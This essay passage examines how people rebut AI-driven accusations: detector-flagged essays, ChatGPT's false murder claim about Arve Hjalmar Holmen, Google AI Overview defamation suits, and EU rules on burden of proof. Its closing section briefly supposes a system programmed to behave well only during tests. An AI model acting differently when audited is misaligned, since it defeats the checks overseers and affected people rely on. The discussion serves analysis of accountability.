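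But a viva tests whether a student understands an essay, which is not quite the same as whether she wrote it. Someone who submits a chatbot's essay can study it the night before, while a student who wrote her own may have forgotten the details after several months. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld a complaint from an international student who said the delay before the viva had affected their recall. The university had not shared its evidence beforehand, and the examiners never let the student explain how they had worked on the assignment. The ombudsman advises universities to take the delay into account and to ask about the writing process as well as the topic.

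Oral questioning can be especially hard for people working in a second language. One international student told examiners about using Google to find synonyms, and the university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator found no such admission in the transcript and partly upheld the complaint, although a separate finding of collusion stood. Because the transcript protected the student, recording a viva seems worthwhile, even though it creates another file about the person questioned.

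Students who are autistic, have a stammer or suffer from severe anxiety may know their essay well and still answer badly in a viva. They can ask for more time or written questions, but usually have to disclose their condition to get them. They may therefore give up as much privacy in a viva as they would by submitting drafts.

Vivas also take staff time, which is one reason universities turned to detectors. A Melbourne tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, but a proper investigation of possible AI use takes about two hours. Asking students for their files takes much less staff time, because the students do most of the collecting.

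## Correcting a chatbot's false accusation

A student accused of cheating can answer with her drafts because the university has questioned a particular essay, but a chatbot can accuse someone who has never been in a dispute with anybody. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy group filed on his behalf, describes him as a private citizen whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. The simplest way to disprove the answer is to show that his sons are alive, but that would bring them into the dispute.

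The answer mixed the invented murders with true details. Euronews (2025) reported that ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, Trondheim. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so ChatGPT could have guessed it by luck. Correctly guessing that he also had three sons is less likely, though nobody has shown where ChatGPT got these details.

### What Holmen asked for

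Holmen first complained to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and received a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the matter to Norway's data protection authority. It relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the accuracy principle, under which an organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. It asked the regulator to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen
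- temporarily restrict OpenAI's processing of his data during the investigation
- consider a fine

The group mentioned only the harm that could follow if the story reached people in his community, and did not try to show that anyone else had read the answer.

The group noyb complained in Norway, although OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary and Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead on a company based there. It argued that the Irish office had no real say over the model and accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies "by inaction". The case went to Ireland anyway. The last entry in the complaint's log (noyb, 2025), dated 30 June 2025, lists the Irish commission as lead authority. The log still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the filing. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's inaccurate personal data, logged as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*,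 was also pending in December 2025, some 19 months after it began.

### Repeating the accusation to deny it

Before the complaint, Holmen was the only person known to have read the answer. Afterwards, newspapers and websites in several countries carried it. Fortune (2025) declined to print the answer in full but still reported his name, his town and the murders he was falsely accused of. These readers learned that the story was false, which a ChatGPT user shown the same answer would not have. That may not be enough for Holmen. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted him as fearing that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

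A denial also confirms whatever it doesn't dispute. Nobody had reason to trust any part of ChatGPT's answer until the complaint explained which parts were right. In the published version, the group blacked out where Holmen lives and the age difference between his sons. But it also called that difference "eerily similar" to the three years in ChatGPT's answer, so blacking it out hides very little.

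Holmen could have complained without being named publicly. A regulator can handle a complaint without publishing it, and a campaign group can publicise one without the person's name. But an anonymous story would probably have put less pressure on OpenAI, and after 20 months without a decision it is hard to call that pressure unnecessary.

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house in Malibu. People had downloaded it from the photographer's website only six times, including twice on behalf of her lawyers. In the month after the suit became news, more than 420,000 people visited the site. Her case is good evidence that a complaint can backfire, but we can't reliably judge from it how often that happens, because requests that quietly succeed get no publicity. Publicity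 also helps Holmen in a way it didn't help Streisand, because anyone who looks him up is now likely to find his denial.

### Why there is no entry to edit

A language model consists of billions of numbers set during training. Software uses them to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the question and the answer so far. The model contains no article about Holmen that could be corrected like a newspaper article or deleted like a photograph on Facewatch's watchlist.

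The software picks each word partly at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. When the training data contains very little about a name, the model still has to continue the sentence. ChatGPT's answer began with the claim that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event", a typical opening for an article about an otherwise unknown person. A crime was a fairly likely continuation after those words.

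Suppose one in every 200 of a model's answers about a man contains a false accusation of murder. If he asks about himself 20 times, he has a 90% chance of never seeing the accusation. If 500 other people ask once each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − (1 − 1/200)⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to check a correction. If the chatbot still made the accusation in one of every 200 answers, a test of 600 answers would have about a 5% chance of missing it. An engineer would need roughly that many answers without the accusation to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen, and the test would cover only one wording of the question. An operator that closes the complaint after one harmless answer has almost no evidence that the correction worked.

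### Filters, retraining and web search

| Remedy | How it works | What can still go wrong | What the operator needs from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Separate software stops any answer containing the name | It blocks true statements and other people with the same name, and a misspelling may get past it | The name |
| Retraining | Engineers adjust the model's numbers using examples of better answers | The accusation may return when someone words the question differently, or in the next model | The name, and perhaps the true facts |
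| Web search | The system looks up web pages and bases its answer on them | The pages may be wrong or concern somebody else | Nothing, if reliable pages exist |

In an earlier dispute over a person's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Filtering prompts is quick but leaves the model unchanged, so the accusation can reappear if somebody switches the filter off or uses the same model through a product without one.

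In his complaint, Holmen asked for retraining, which would change the model itself, but it is unclear what "accurate results" about a private man would be. To train ChatGPT on the correct names and ages of his children, OpenAI would first have to collect them, and ChatGPT might then reveal them to strangers. Training it on denials could also backfire, since a sentence stating that Holmen did not murder his sons still puts his name next to a murder. The best answer for him is probably that ChatGPT has no reliable information about him.

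Web search seems to have stopped the false story. By March 2025 ChatGPT no longer repeated it, and heise online reports that the privacy group noyb credited the chatbot's new access to the internet. But in its complaint, noyb wrote only that search might make the output less likely. The original conversation also remained in place. A search for Holmen now probably turns up articles about his complaint. If so, even an accurate answer about him will mention murders that never happened.

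Search can also cause false accusations. In the Munich case described below, Google's system searched the web, found a law firm's warning about other businesses and applied it to two publishers that the warning didn't mention.

### What a name filter reveals

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found several other names that had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation.

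Hood and Turley had both spoken publicly about the false statements, so the filters revealed little new about either man. A filter would reveal more about someone who had complained privately. An outsider could ask ChatGPT about her, see the answer break off, and try a few similar names to rule out a general fault. If only her name failed, the most likely explanation would be that she, or somebody with the same name, had complained. An employer could test a list of job applicants this way in an afternoon. The filter would not show what ChatGPT had said about an applicant, so the employer might imagine something worse.

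People can also guess wrong about why a name is filtered. Some users assumed the Mayer filter protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who then had to deny requesting it. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

A filter would reveal less if it returned the same reply that ChatGPT gives about people it has no reliable information on, because a filtered name would then look like an unknown one. This would suit Holmen better than Hood, because people expect a chatbot to have information about a mayor.

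### What the removal forms ask for

An operator can investigate an answer only if it knows how the answer was produced. The removal form that OpenAI opened in 2023 asked for the person's name and country, the prompts that had produced the answer, and screenshots. Since there is no entry to point to, the prompts are the closest thing to a way of locating the answer. Sending them gives the company a file containing the accusation and the person's name, and a careless screenshot may also show what else she asked the chatbot that day.

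LG München I (2026), a ruling by a regional court in Munich, shows how Google handled one complaint. On 2 February 2026, lawyers for two publishing companies complained to Google by letter and email that an AI Overview, the summary Google's software writes above its search results, had linked the companies to scams. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

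Google argued in court that the complaint had not explained why the statements were untrue, or why they concerned the two companies at all. On that view, people should rebut an AI Overview sentence by sentence before Google has to act. Someone the software has called a sex offender might feel obliged to attach a criminal record certificate. The Munich judges rejected the argument. After the complaint, Google could have compared its summary with its source web pages without needing anything more from the companies.

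### Three claims against Google

| | Ashley MacIsaac | Robby Starbuck | Two Munich publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Ontario | Delaware | Munich |
| False statements | Sexual offences and a place on the sex offender registry | Sexual assault, criminal convictions and much else | Scams and subscription traps |
| Evidence that others saw them | A concert host showed him the summary | Two unnamed people, and a figure supplied by the chatbot | Emails and a printout |
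| Remedy sought | $1.5 million | Damages | An order to stop |
| Outcome | He ended the suit on 29 July 2026 | The judge let it proceed on 24 July 2026 | Interim order on 28 May 2026 |

MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, seemed to have the clearest evidence of publication and harm. He learned of the AI Overview in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with it and cancelled one of his concerts. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly. Under Ontario's defamation law, a claimant has to show that the words would damage his reputation, referred to him and reached at least one other person. The court then presumes that the words were false and caused harm, and the defendant has to prove them true. MacIsaac also claimed that Google had designed the AI Overview defectively, and proving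 this would have required evidence about how the software works.

MacIsaac discontinued his suit against Google five months after filing it, and no court tested his claims. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, notes that the notice gave no reason and that neither MacIsaac nor Google responded to questions. The article also describes his past financial difficulties, though not as an explanation, so readers who came to learn about a false accusation also learned about his debts.

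### What Starbuck has to prove

Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has a harder case to prove. In *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025), he accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge refused Google's request to dismiss the suit. The opinion lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including claims that Starbuck had raped a minor, shot a man in the leg and mistreated an ex-wife who does not exist. Anyone can now read all 22 in a public court document that bears his name.

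In Delaware, a claimant must show that a statement was defamatory, referred to him, reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and caused injury. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must also prove "actual malice". This requires clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Under American law, a private person such as Holmen usually has to prove only negligence.

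Much of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot he is suing over. He alleges that its answers included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A language model ordinarily cannot see how many users have received an answer, and a system that invented an ex-wife could also have invented that figure. Adams accepted the allegations only because the test in Delaware at this stage is whether success is possible, a lower bar than the one in federal courts. She called the bias theory "sensational", as does Calvert (2026) in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

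His own warnings to Google are better evidence. He had posted complaints on X since 2023 and sent two notices that reached Google's lawyers in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If those notices identified the same falsehoods, they could help show that Google knew about them. Someone who stays silent to protect her privacy would have no record of such warnings if she later sued.

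Starbuck's suit against Google seeks damages for outputs that came after those of its older chatbot, Bard. The Bard statements are only background evidence of malice, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the ruling as exposing Google to liability for Bard. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and then dropped the case.

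### What the Munich publishers had to prove

The two Munich publishers had to prove far less. To get an order stopping the statements, German law did not require them to prove that Google was at fault or that they had lost money. LG München I found that Google had displayed the AI Overview, based on emails with copies of it attached and a printout of a later results page. The judges required Google to show that the worst statements were true because those statements could seriously damage a business. Google offered hostile customer reviews, but the judges did not accept anonymous complaints as proof.

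The publishers' main rebuttal evidence was one sworn statement that they had no connection with the dubious firms in the summary. The statement did not mention a further claim that they worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, so the publishers lost on that point. Claimants who read the ruling may disclose more in their sworn statements than turns out to be necessary.

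Even this case led to some unwanted disclosure. The judgment describes customers' complaints about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service, and the published version removes most of the companies' names but misses a few. Google's newer summary warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm "mentioned in a similar context", so the two names still appeared together.

Google also argued that the order was unnecessary because the original text no longer appeared. The judges replied that its software might generate the statements again, and prohibited the statements under threat of fines of up to €250,000. Such a ban is more useful than deleting one answer when a system writes a new answer each time.

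Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts generally hold search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. But the Munich judges treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement because it drew connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and planned to appeal, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The order is interim, and the claimants are companies, which the GDPR does not protect. Holmen could rely on the GDPR, which has a different test for proving that data are inaccurate.

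### What a defamation suit opens to inspection

Truth is a defence to defamation, so the parties may have to exchange evidence about each false statement. A defendant who maintained that Starbuck might have a criminal record could ask about every arrest, and one who raised the invented ex-wife could ask about his marriages. Google does not contend that the 22 outputs are true, which should keep many of these questions out of the case. An operator that admits early that a statement is false protects much of the claimant's privacy, and gives up little if it has no evidence that the statement is true.

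Even after such an admission, someone who claims lost work may have to show contracts and earnings, and the defendant can look for other causes of the loss. Starbuck claims emotional distress, and his complaint already describes death threats and his fear of an attack on his family. Google could seek medical records about that distress, as xAI could in the Grok suit.

His conversations with the chatbot are also relevant, because Google suspects that leading questions produced the chatbot's supposed admissions, and it can only find out by reading what he typed. Someone who uses one account for everything might then have to separate those exchanges from questions about their health or marriage.

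A claimant may also have to identify the people who saw the accusation. Two people approached Starbuck in 2025 after reading Google's output, and he has not named them publicly. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that Google would probably need their names and testimony. His complaint also lists his children and colleagues among the recipients. As in the Grok suit, a pseudonym would not hide a private claimant's name from the witnesses.

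### The case for requiring publication and harm

Defamation law protects a person's reputation, which an answer that nobody else reads cannot damage. Without a publication requirement, people could also manufacture claims. In the earlier example, a man who asked the same question 600 times would have about a 95% chance of being accused of murder at least once, and could then sue over it. Chatbots produce answers so easily that people would be tempted to do this.

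Even publication to another person may do no harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after evidence showed that the recipient had not believed a false statement about the claimant, and that a reasonable reader in that position would not have believed it either. OpenAI had also displayed accuracy warnings. Adams declined to apply the ruling to Starbuck so early in the case, partly because Delaware does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement. But the Georgia approach has some appeal when the claimant wants compensation, because a warning and a sceptical reader both make harm less likely.

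There is also a free speech argument. Adams cites a federal appeals court that wanted judges to dismiss weak defamation suits quickly, so that reporters and other speakers keep "the breathing room they need to pursue the truth". If every false answer created a right to damages, operators might filter the names of people likely to sue. Users would then lose true information about politicians and executives, who can best afford lawyers.

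These arguments are weaker where the claimant cannot see who received an answer. The nurse whom a chatbot accused of stealing drugs would have to ask patients and colleagues whether they had read the accusation, which would repeat it to people who might not have seen it. The operator may have logs that could show who received it. A court could order the operator to search them and tell her only how many users received the accusation, without telling those users that she had asked.

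Publication and harm also matter much less when the person wants only a correction. Holmen has not asked the regulator for money. If he had to wait until a neighbour read that he had killed his children, the correction would come too late to prevent the harm he fears. An operator still needs some evidence that its system produced the statement, but a copy of the answer should normally be enough.

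## How much proof the law may demand, and from whom

Holmen's complaint rests on the GDPR, which entitles him to accurate data but does not specify how he must prove an error. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has filled part of this gap in two judgments, one about Google's search results and the other about a refugee's entry in a Hungarian register. Together they leave the first burden of proof on the person who says the data is wrong, but limit how intrusive the required proof may be.

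### Google and the investment managers

In 2015 a website published three articles criticising a German investment group. One showed a director of the group in a luxury car, in a helicopter and in front of an aeroplane. Other publications had accused the website's operator of printing hostile reports about companies and then offering to delete them for money. The director and his partner, whom the court papers call TU and RE, asked Google to stop linking to the articles when people searched for their names, arguing that they contained false claims. Google refused, saying it did not know whether the claims were false.

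Two courts in Cologne ruled for Google, the second partly because TU and RE had not proved the articles wrong. Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought it unfair to put the whole burden on either side. Because TU and RE, unlike Google, knew whether the articles were true, the court suggested that people in their position should first seek at least a provisional ruling against the website, where they could reasonably do so.

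In *TU, RE v Google LLC* (2022), the CJEU rejected that suggestion as an unreasonable burden. The person must show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. But she only has to provide evidence she can reasonably be required to look for in the circumstances, and she does not normally need a court ruling before writing to Google. If her evidence makes the error obvious, Google must remove the link. Otherwise, Google may refuse, and she can take the matter to a regulator or a court.

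The judges also held that a search engine does not have to investigate. Giovanni Pitruzzella, the Advocate General who advised them, had proposed that Google make its own checks and, where possible, contact the publisher. The judges feared that search engines would avoid this work by removing almost everything people complained about, including articles the public needed to read.

"Manifest" inaccuracy is a demanding standard. When the case returned to Germany in 2023, the Federal Court of Justice found that TU and RE had not met it, so Google could keep the links. The court did order Google to stop showing the photographs as thumbnails, which the CJEU had treated as a separate question. The standard also applies only to facts, because nobody can prove an opinion false, so a student could use it to contest a claim that a chatbot wrote her essay but not a claim that the essay was dull.

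### The refugee in *Deldits*

In 2014 Hungary's asylum authority granted VP, an Iranian, refugee status on the basis of his transgender identity, but registered him as female. He had supported his asylum claim with certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology, which recorded that he was born female and that his gender identity was male. In 2022 he used the same certificates to request a correction under Article 16 of the GDPR. The authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

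The CJEU ruled on 13 March 2025 that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose for which an authority collected it, according to the court's summary, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025). If Hungary recorded gender to identify refugees, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which VP lived. International Law Observer's *CJEU Rules in Favor of Trans Refugee Seeking Gender Identity Correction* stresses that the authority already knew his gender identity when it made the entry, so it was wrong from the start.

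On proof, the judges held that an authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably require of the person. It may never require evidence of surgery. They gave three reasons:

- Hungary had imposed the requirement through administrative practice, whereas the GDPR allows a state to restrict the right to rectification only by legislation.
- The requirement undermined the essence of the rights to bodily integrity and private life. In extracts published in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) (FRA is the EU's fundamental rights agency), the judges describe gender identity as one of the most intimate aspects of private life.
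- The requirement was unnecessary, because a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, could be enough to keep the register reliable.

The last reason still permits considerable intrusion, since a psychiatric diagnosis is among the most sensitive documents a person can have. VP gave up little privacy by relying on his, because Hungary had held it for eight years. Someone whose identity the authority did not already know might have to disclose a diagnosis for the first time.

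### A ceiling on intrusive proof

Neither case concerned AI, so applying them to a fraud flag or a detector score is an inference that a court could reject. Read together, they suggest the following test:

1. The person has to offer some evidence that the data is wrong, because a bare denial is not enough.
2. The operator may ask only for evidence that she can reasonably be expected to find.
3. The operator may not insist on a more intrusive item if a less intrusive one would settle the matter.
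4. The operator may never make a demand that undermines the essence of a fundamental right, even if the answer would be conclusive.

The ban on proof of surgery is a weak precedent for banning requests for documents. The Hungarian practice pressured people to change their bodies through surgery they might not want. Requiring a bank statement exposes private facts but has no comparable effect. The rule about less intrusive evidence applies to documents much more easily, because it follows from the principle of proportionality, which applies throughout EU data protection law.

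The Google judgment may also fit other organisations less well. The judges excused Google from investigating because it only linked to articles by other people and because removing the links could restrict free expression. A university that accuses its own student and a tax authority that stops a payment can both check the facts far more easily than Google could. The university made the accusation itself, and the tax authority may already hold the records that would clear the claimant.

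Other parts of the GDPR support the same conclusion. Article 5(2) makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that its data is accurate. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the organisation verifies it, which implies that the organisation will do some checking. If operators had to investigate every denial in full, they could fairly object that guilty people would deny everything and leave them to do the work. That objection is weak if operators only have to search their own files.

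### Browsing histories and bank statements

Suppose a university in the EU demanded a student's full browsing history, as officers in Australia did, and an EU benefits office demanded three months of bank statements, as HMRC did. (The CJEU's rulings bind neither Australia nor, since Brexit, the United Kingdom.)

| | Full browsing history | Three months of bank statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | A chatbot wrote the essay | The claimant has moved abroad |
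| Value as evidence | Low, since she could have used another device | Fairly high, since regular local purchases suggest that she lives there |
| Less revealing alternatives | Version history, drafts, questions about the essay | Payroll records the office can already search, or a few dated purchases |
| Likely result under the test | Unreasonable | Unreasonable for most employees, arguable for people with no other records |

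The demand for a browsing history seems to fail easily, because a version history is less intrusive and better evidence. A narrower request might pass. For example, if the student says she found a quotation in a library database on a particular afternoon, the panel could reasonably ask for the browsing history entry that shows it.

Bank statements are harder to assess because their value depends on the accusation. A claimant accused of moving abroad could black out everything except her purchases at a local supermarket. If the office suspected undeclared income, she would have to show every deposit, as Lipps did, though perhaps not where she spent the money.

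In practice, the operator decides first what is reasonable, and a court may not correct a mistake for years. The test also limits only what an operator may demand, so it would not stop the unravelling that Peppet describes.

### When the operator decides what a record means

Limiting how much proof a person must give helps little if the operator can define its record so that the proof is irrelevant. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) reports that the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, did something like this after *Deldits*. A transgender woman had asked the authorities to change the "sex" entry in the national register of personal data and addresses from male to female. The Kúria refused, reasoning that this register copies its entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth, so the entry was accurate however she lived. It distinguished *Deldits*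 on the ground that the asylum register in that case was a primary record of identity.

Szabó, who heads the legal aid service of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, advised the woman's lawyer, so his account of the ruling comes from one side. The ruling was unpublished when he reported it in March 2026. He argues that officials use the register to identify people as they are now, so an entry that no longer matches how a person lives makes identification harder. He planned to take the case to Hungary's Constitutional Court.

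Under the Kúria's reasoning, no evidence could have helped the woman, because the authority did not dispute how she lived. A university could likewise argue that "84% AI" accurately records its detector's output, whoever wrote the essay. The ICO takes a related view of face matches that a system merely suggests. The CJEU's focus on purpose offers an answer. If the university keeps the score to decide whether the student cheated, it should judge the record's accuracy by whether she cheated.

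### Shifting the burden in product liability

Both judgments concern people who want a record corrected or a link removed. Someone who wants compensation for harm done by an AI product can sometimes shift part of the burden of proof to the company under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

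The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court must presume the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

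| What the claimant must prove | Can a court presume it? | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Yes | The company's files |
| Causal link | Yes | The company's files and the claimant's own history |
| Damage | No | The claimant's medical or financial records |

Under the presumptions, claimants do not have to understand the company's software, but they must still document their own injuries, which accounts for most of the burden of disclosure.

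Once a claimant has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also order her to disclose evidence if the company shows that it needs that evidence for its defence. The court must limit disclosure by either side to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider everyone's legitimate interests, including those of third parties. The directive expressly requires courts to have powers to keep a defendant's trade secrets confidential during and after the case. It has no equally specific provision for a claimant's therapy notes, though the general limits and data protection law still apply to them.

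Suppose a company launches a "nudify" app in 2027 and somebody uses it on a photograph of a teacher in Lyon, who develops depression. She may be able to obtain the company's safety tests, and if the company withholds them, the court must presume the app was defective. But the company could ask for her earlier medical records to argue she was already depressed.

Her damage would at least be of a kind that the directive covers. The directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property, the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work, and losses that follow from these. Personal injury includes psychological harm, but under the directive's preamble it must be medically recognised and certified, and must affect the victim's general state of health. A woman who was humiliated but not ill would get nothing under these rules. The preamble also rules out claims based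 only on a privacy infringement, discrimination or pure economic loss. A parent who had only lost several weeks of benefit could not claim under the directive, even if a learned model had flagged her.

Holmen would probably fail too, since he has not claimed a medical injury. OpenAI could also point out that the preamble does not treat information as a product. Holmen might answer that the defect lies in the software that invents the information. The text does not clearly settle this.

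A second proposal, the *EU AI Liability Directive*, might have helped with some of the excluded harms. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to adjust the burden of proof in fault-based claims, which national law may allow for a wider range of damage. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claimants would still have had to prove their damage, so the directive would have done more to give them access to companies' evidence than to protect their privacy.

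### Finding out what there is to rebut

People can disclose less when they know exactly what they have to disprove. If HMRC had told a parent at the start which flight it thought she had taken, she could have looked for proof about that flight instead of documenting her life in the UK. Three European rights could help people get this information, but each has limits.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions and does not require them to attach evidence. But it does not apply where a statute authorises the decision, as one often would for benefits. The statute itself must then provide the safeguards, which may differ from those in Article 22(3).

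Operators can also avoid Article 22 by involving a human, though this has become harder in the EU. In SCHUFA (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A fraud flag may therefore still fall under Article 22 if the official who reviews the flags approves almost all of them.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone. It gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes making decisions about essential public benefits and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. It is less clear whether the list covers a detector that checks an essay written at home.

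The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. The article also does not limit the evidence an organisation may ask for in reply.

A person can already make a subject access request, as Ian Clayton did after Home Bargains ejected him. A GDPR amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would, as first drafted, let an organisation refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive.

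Somebody who requests her data to correct a false accusation is plainly protecting her data, but an organisation might object if she also planned to use it in a disciplinary appeal or a lawsuit. To answer that objection, she might have to reveal her plans to her opponent. Under the present rules she doesn't have to give a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient could obtain a free first copy of dental records even to prepare a claim against the dentist.

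The court has also been cautious about calling people abusive. Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments* (2026) describes a man who sent 77 complaints to the Austrian data protection authority in 20 months. The court held that the number alone did not make them excessive and that the authority had to establish abusive intent. That ruling concerned complaints to a regulator, but the same requirement would make the proposed restriction on access requests considerably safer.

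### Stewart's study of 168 cases

Stewart (*Beyond Explanation*, 2026) argues that an explanation is of little use to people who cannot check it. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, credit, policing and public benefits. For each case, Stewart recorded whether the people affected had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system, and whether they obtained a favourable result, such as a judgment or a settlement of at least $50,000.

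| Access to evidence | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Still open | Success in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The one success without access came when California's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts after public outcry and political pressure. Six of the eight failures with access were suits against online platforms, which a federal law, Section 230, largely protects from liability for what users post.

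The contrast is striking, but only 11 cases without access had ended. If all 17 open cases in that group succeeded and all 31 in the other group failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on unfinished cases. Another of the study's tables lists 12 failures without access instead of ten.

Stewart classified every case alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47. This shows that Stewart applied the definitions consistently, but it doesn't show whether another researcher would have agreed.

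Part of the association may also come from how Stewart classified access. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. Claimants who can make specific claims tend to have stronger cases anyway.

Stewart accepts that the difference almost certainly reflects selection effects. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, claimants with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed, and companies that expect embarrassing disclosures may settle. The study therefore doesn't show that giving everyone access would raise their chances from 9% to 93%.

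The study gives some reason to doubt that Article 86 will be enough. Among people with access to evidence, 94% of those who received a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 94% of those who received none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed. Four cases can't establish much, but they fit the argument. The study did not record how much private information claimants had to reveal to win.

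### Testing a system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes a right that would give people evidence without a lawsuit and without requiring companies to publish their software. It would work roughly like this:

1. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the person asks to test the version of the system that was used on her.
2. She submits up to 50 altered copies of her own information.
3. The system returns a new score for each copy, but reveals nothing about its internal workings.
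4. If a change that should not matter makes a large enough difference, she can appeal, and the organisation must justify the difference.

Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 on a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. A different name raises it to 0.58. A difference would count if, for example, it turned a rejection into an acceptance or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Changing the graduation year turns her rejection into an acceptance, so the employer has to explain why the year matters.

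Maria reveals less than she would in a lawsuit, but the employer can still learn from her choice of tests. It already had her graduation year and name, and now learns that she suspects discrimination over her age or background. Other tests would reveal new facts. An applicant with an unexplained two-year career gap might submit one copy that attributes it to cancer treatment and another that attributes it to travel. Anyone who read both could make a good guess at what had happened. Stewart wants organisations to keep test records for three years, which would help with enforcement but also preserve the information behind such guesses.

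Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 tests, covering traits such as age and ethnicity, that would run automatically for everyone who asked. This would reduce the risk because the employer would learn only that Maria had requested the tests, not which trait worried her. The applicant with the career gap might still need a test of her own, but she could hide it among tests of several invented explanations.

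For fraud detection systems, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, because a dishonest claimant could use them to learn how to avoid detection. A parent accused of benefit fraud would then have to confide in another stranger, though this one would work for her.

Companies could also cheat by programming a system to behave well during tests. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud by carmakers and proposes unannounced audits. These would help, but the person running the test could not detect the deception herself.

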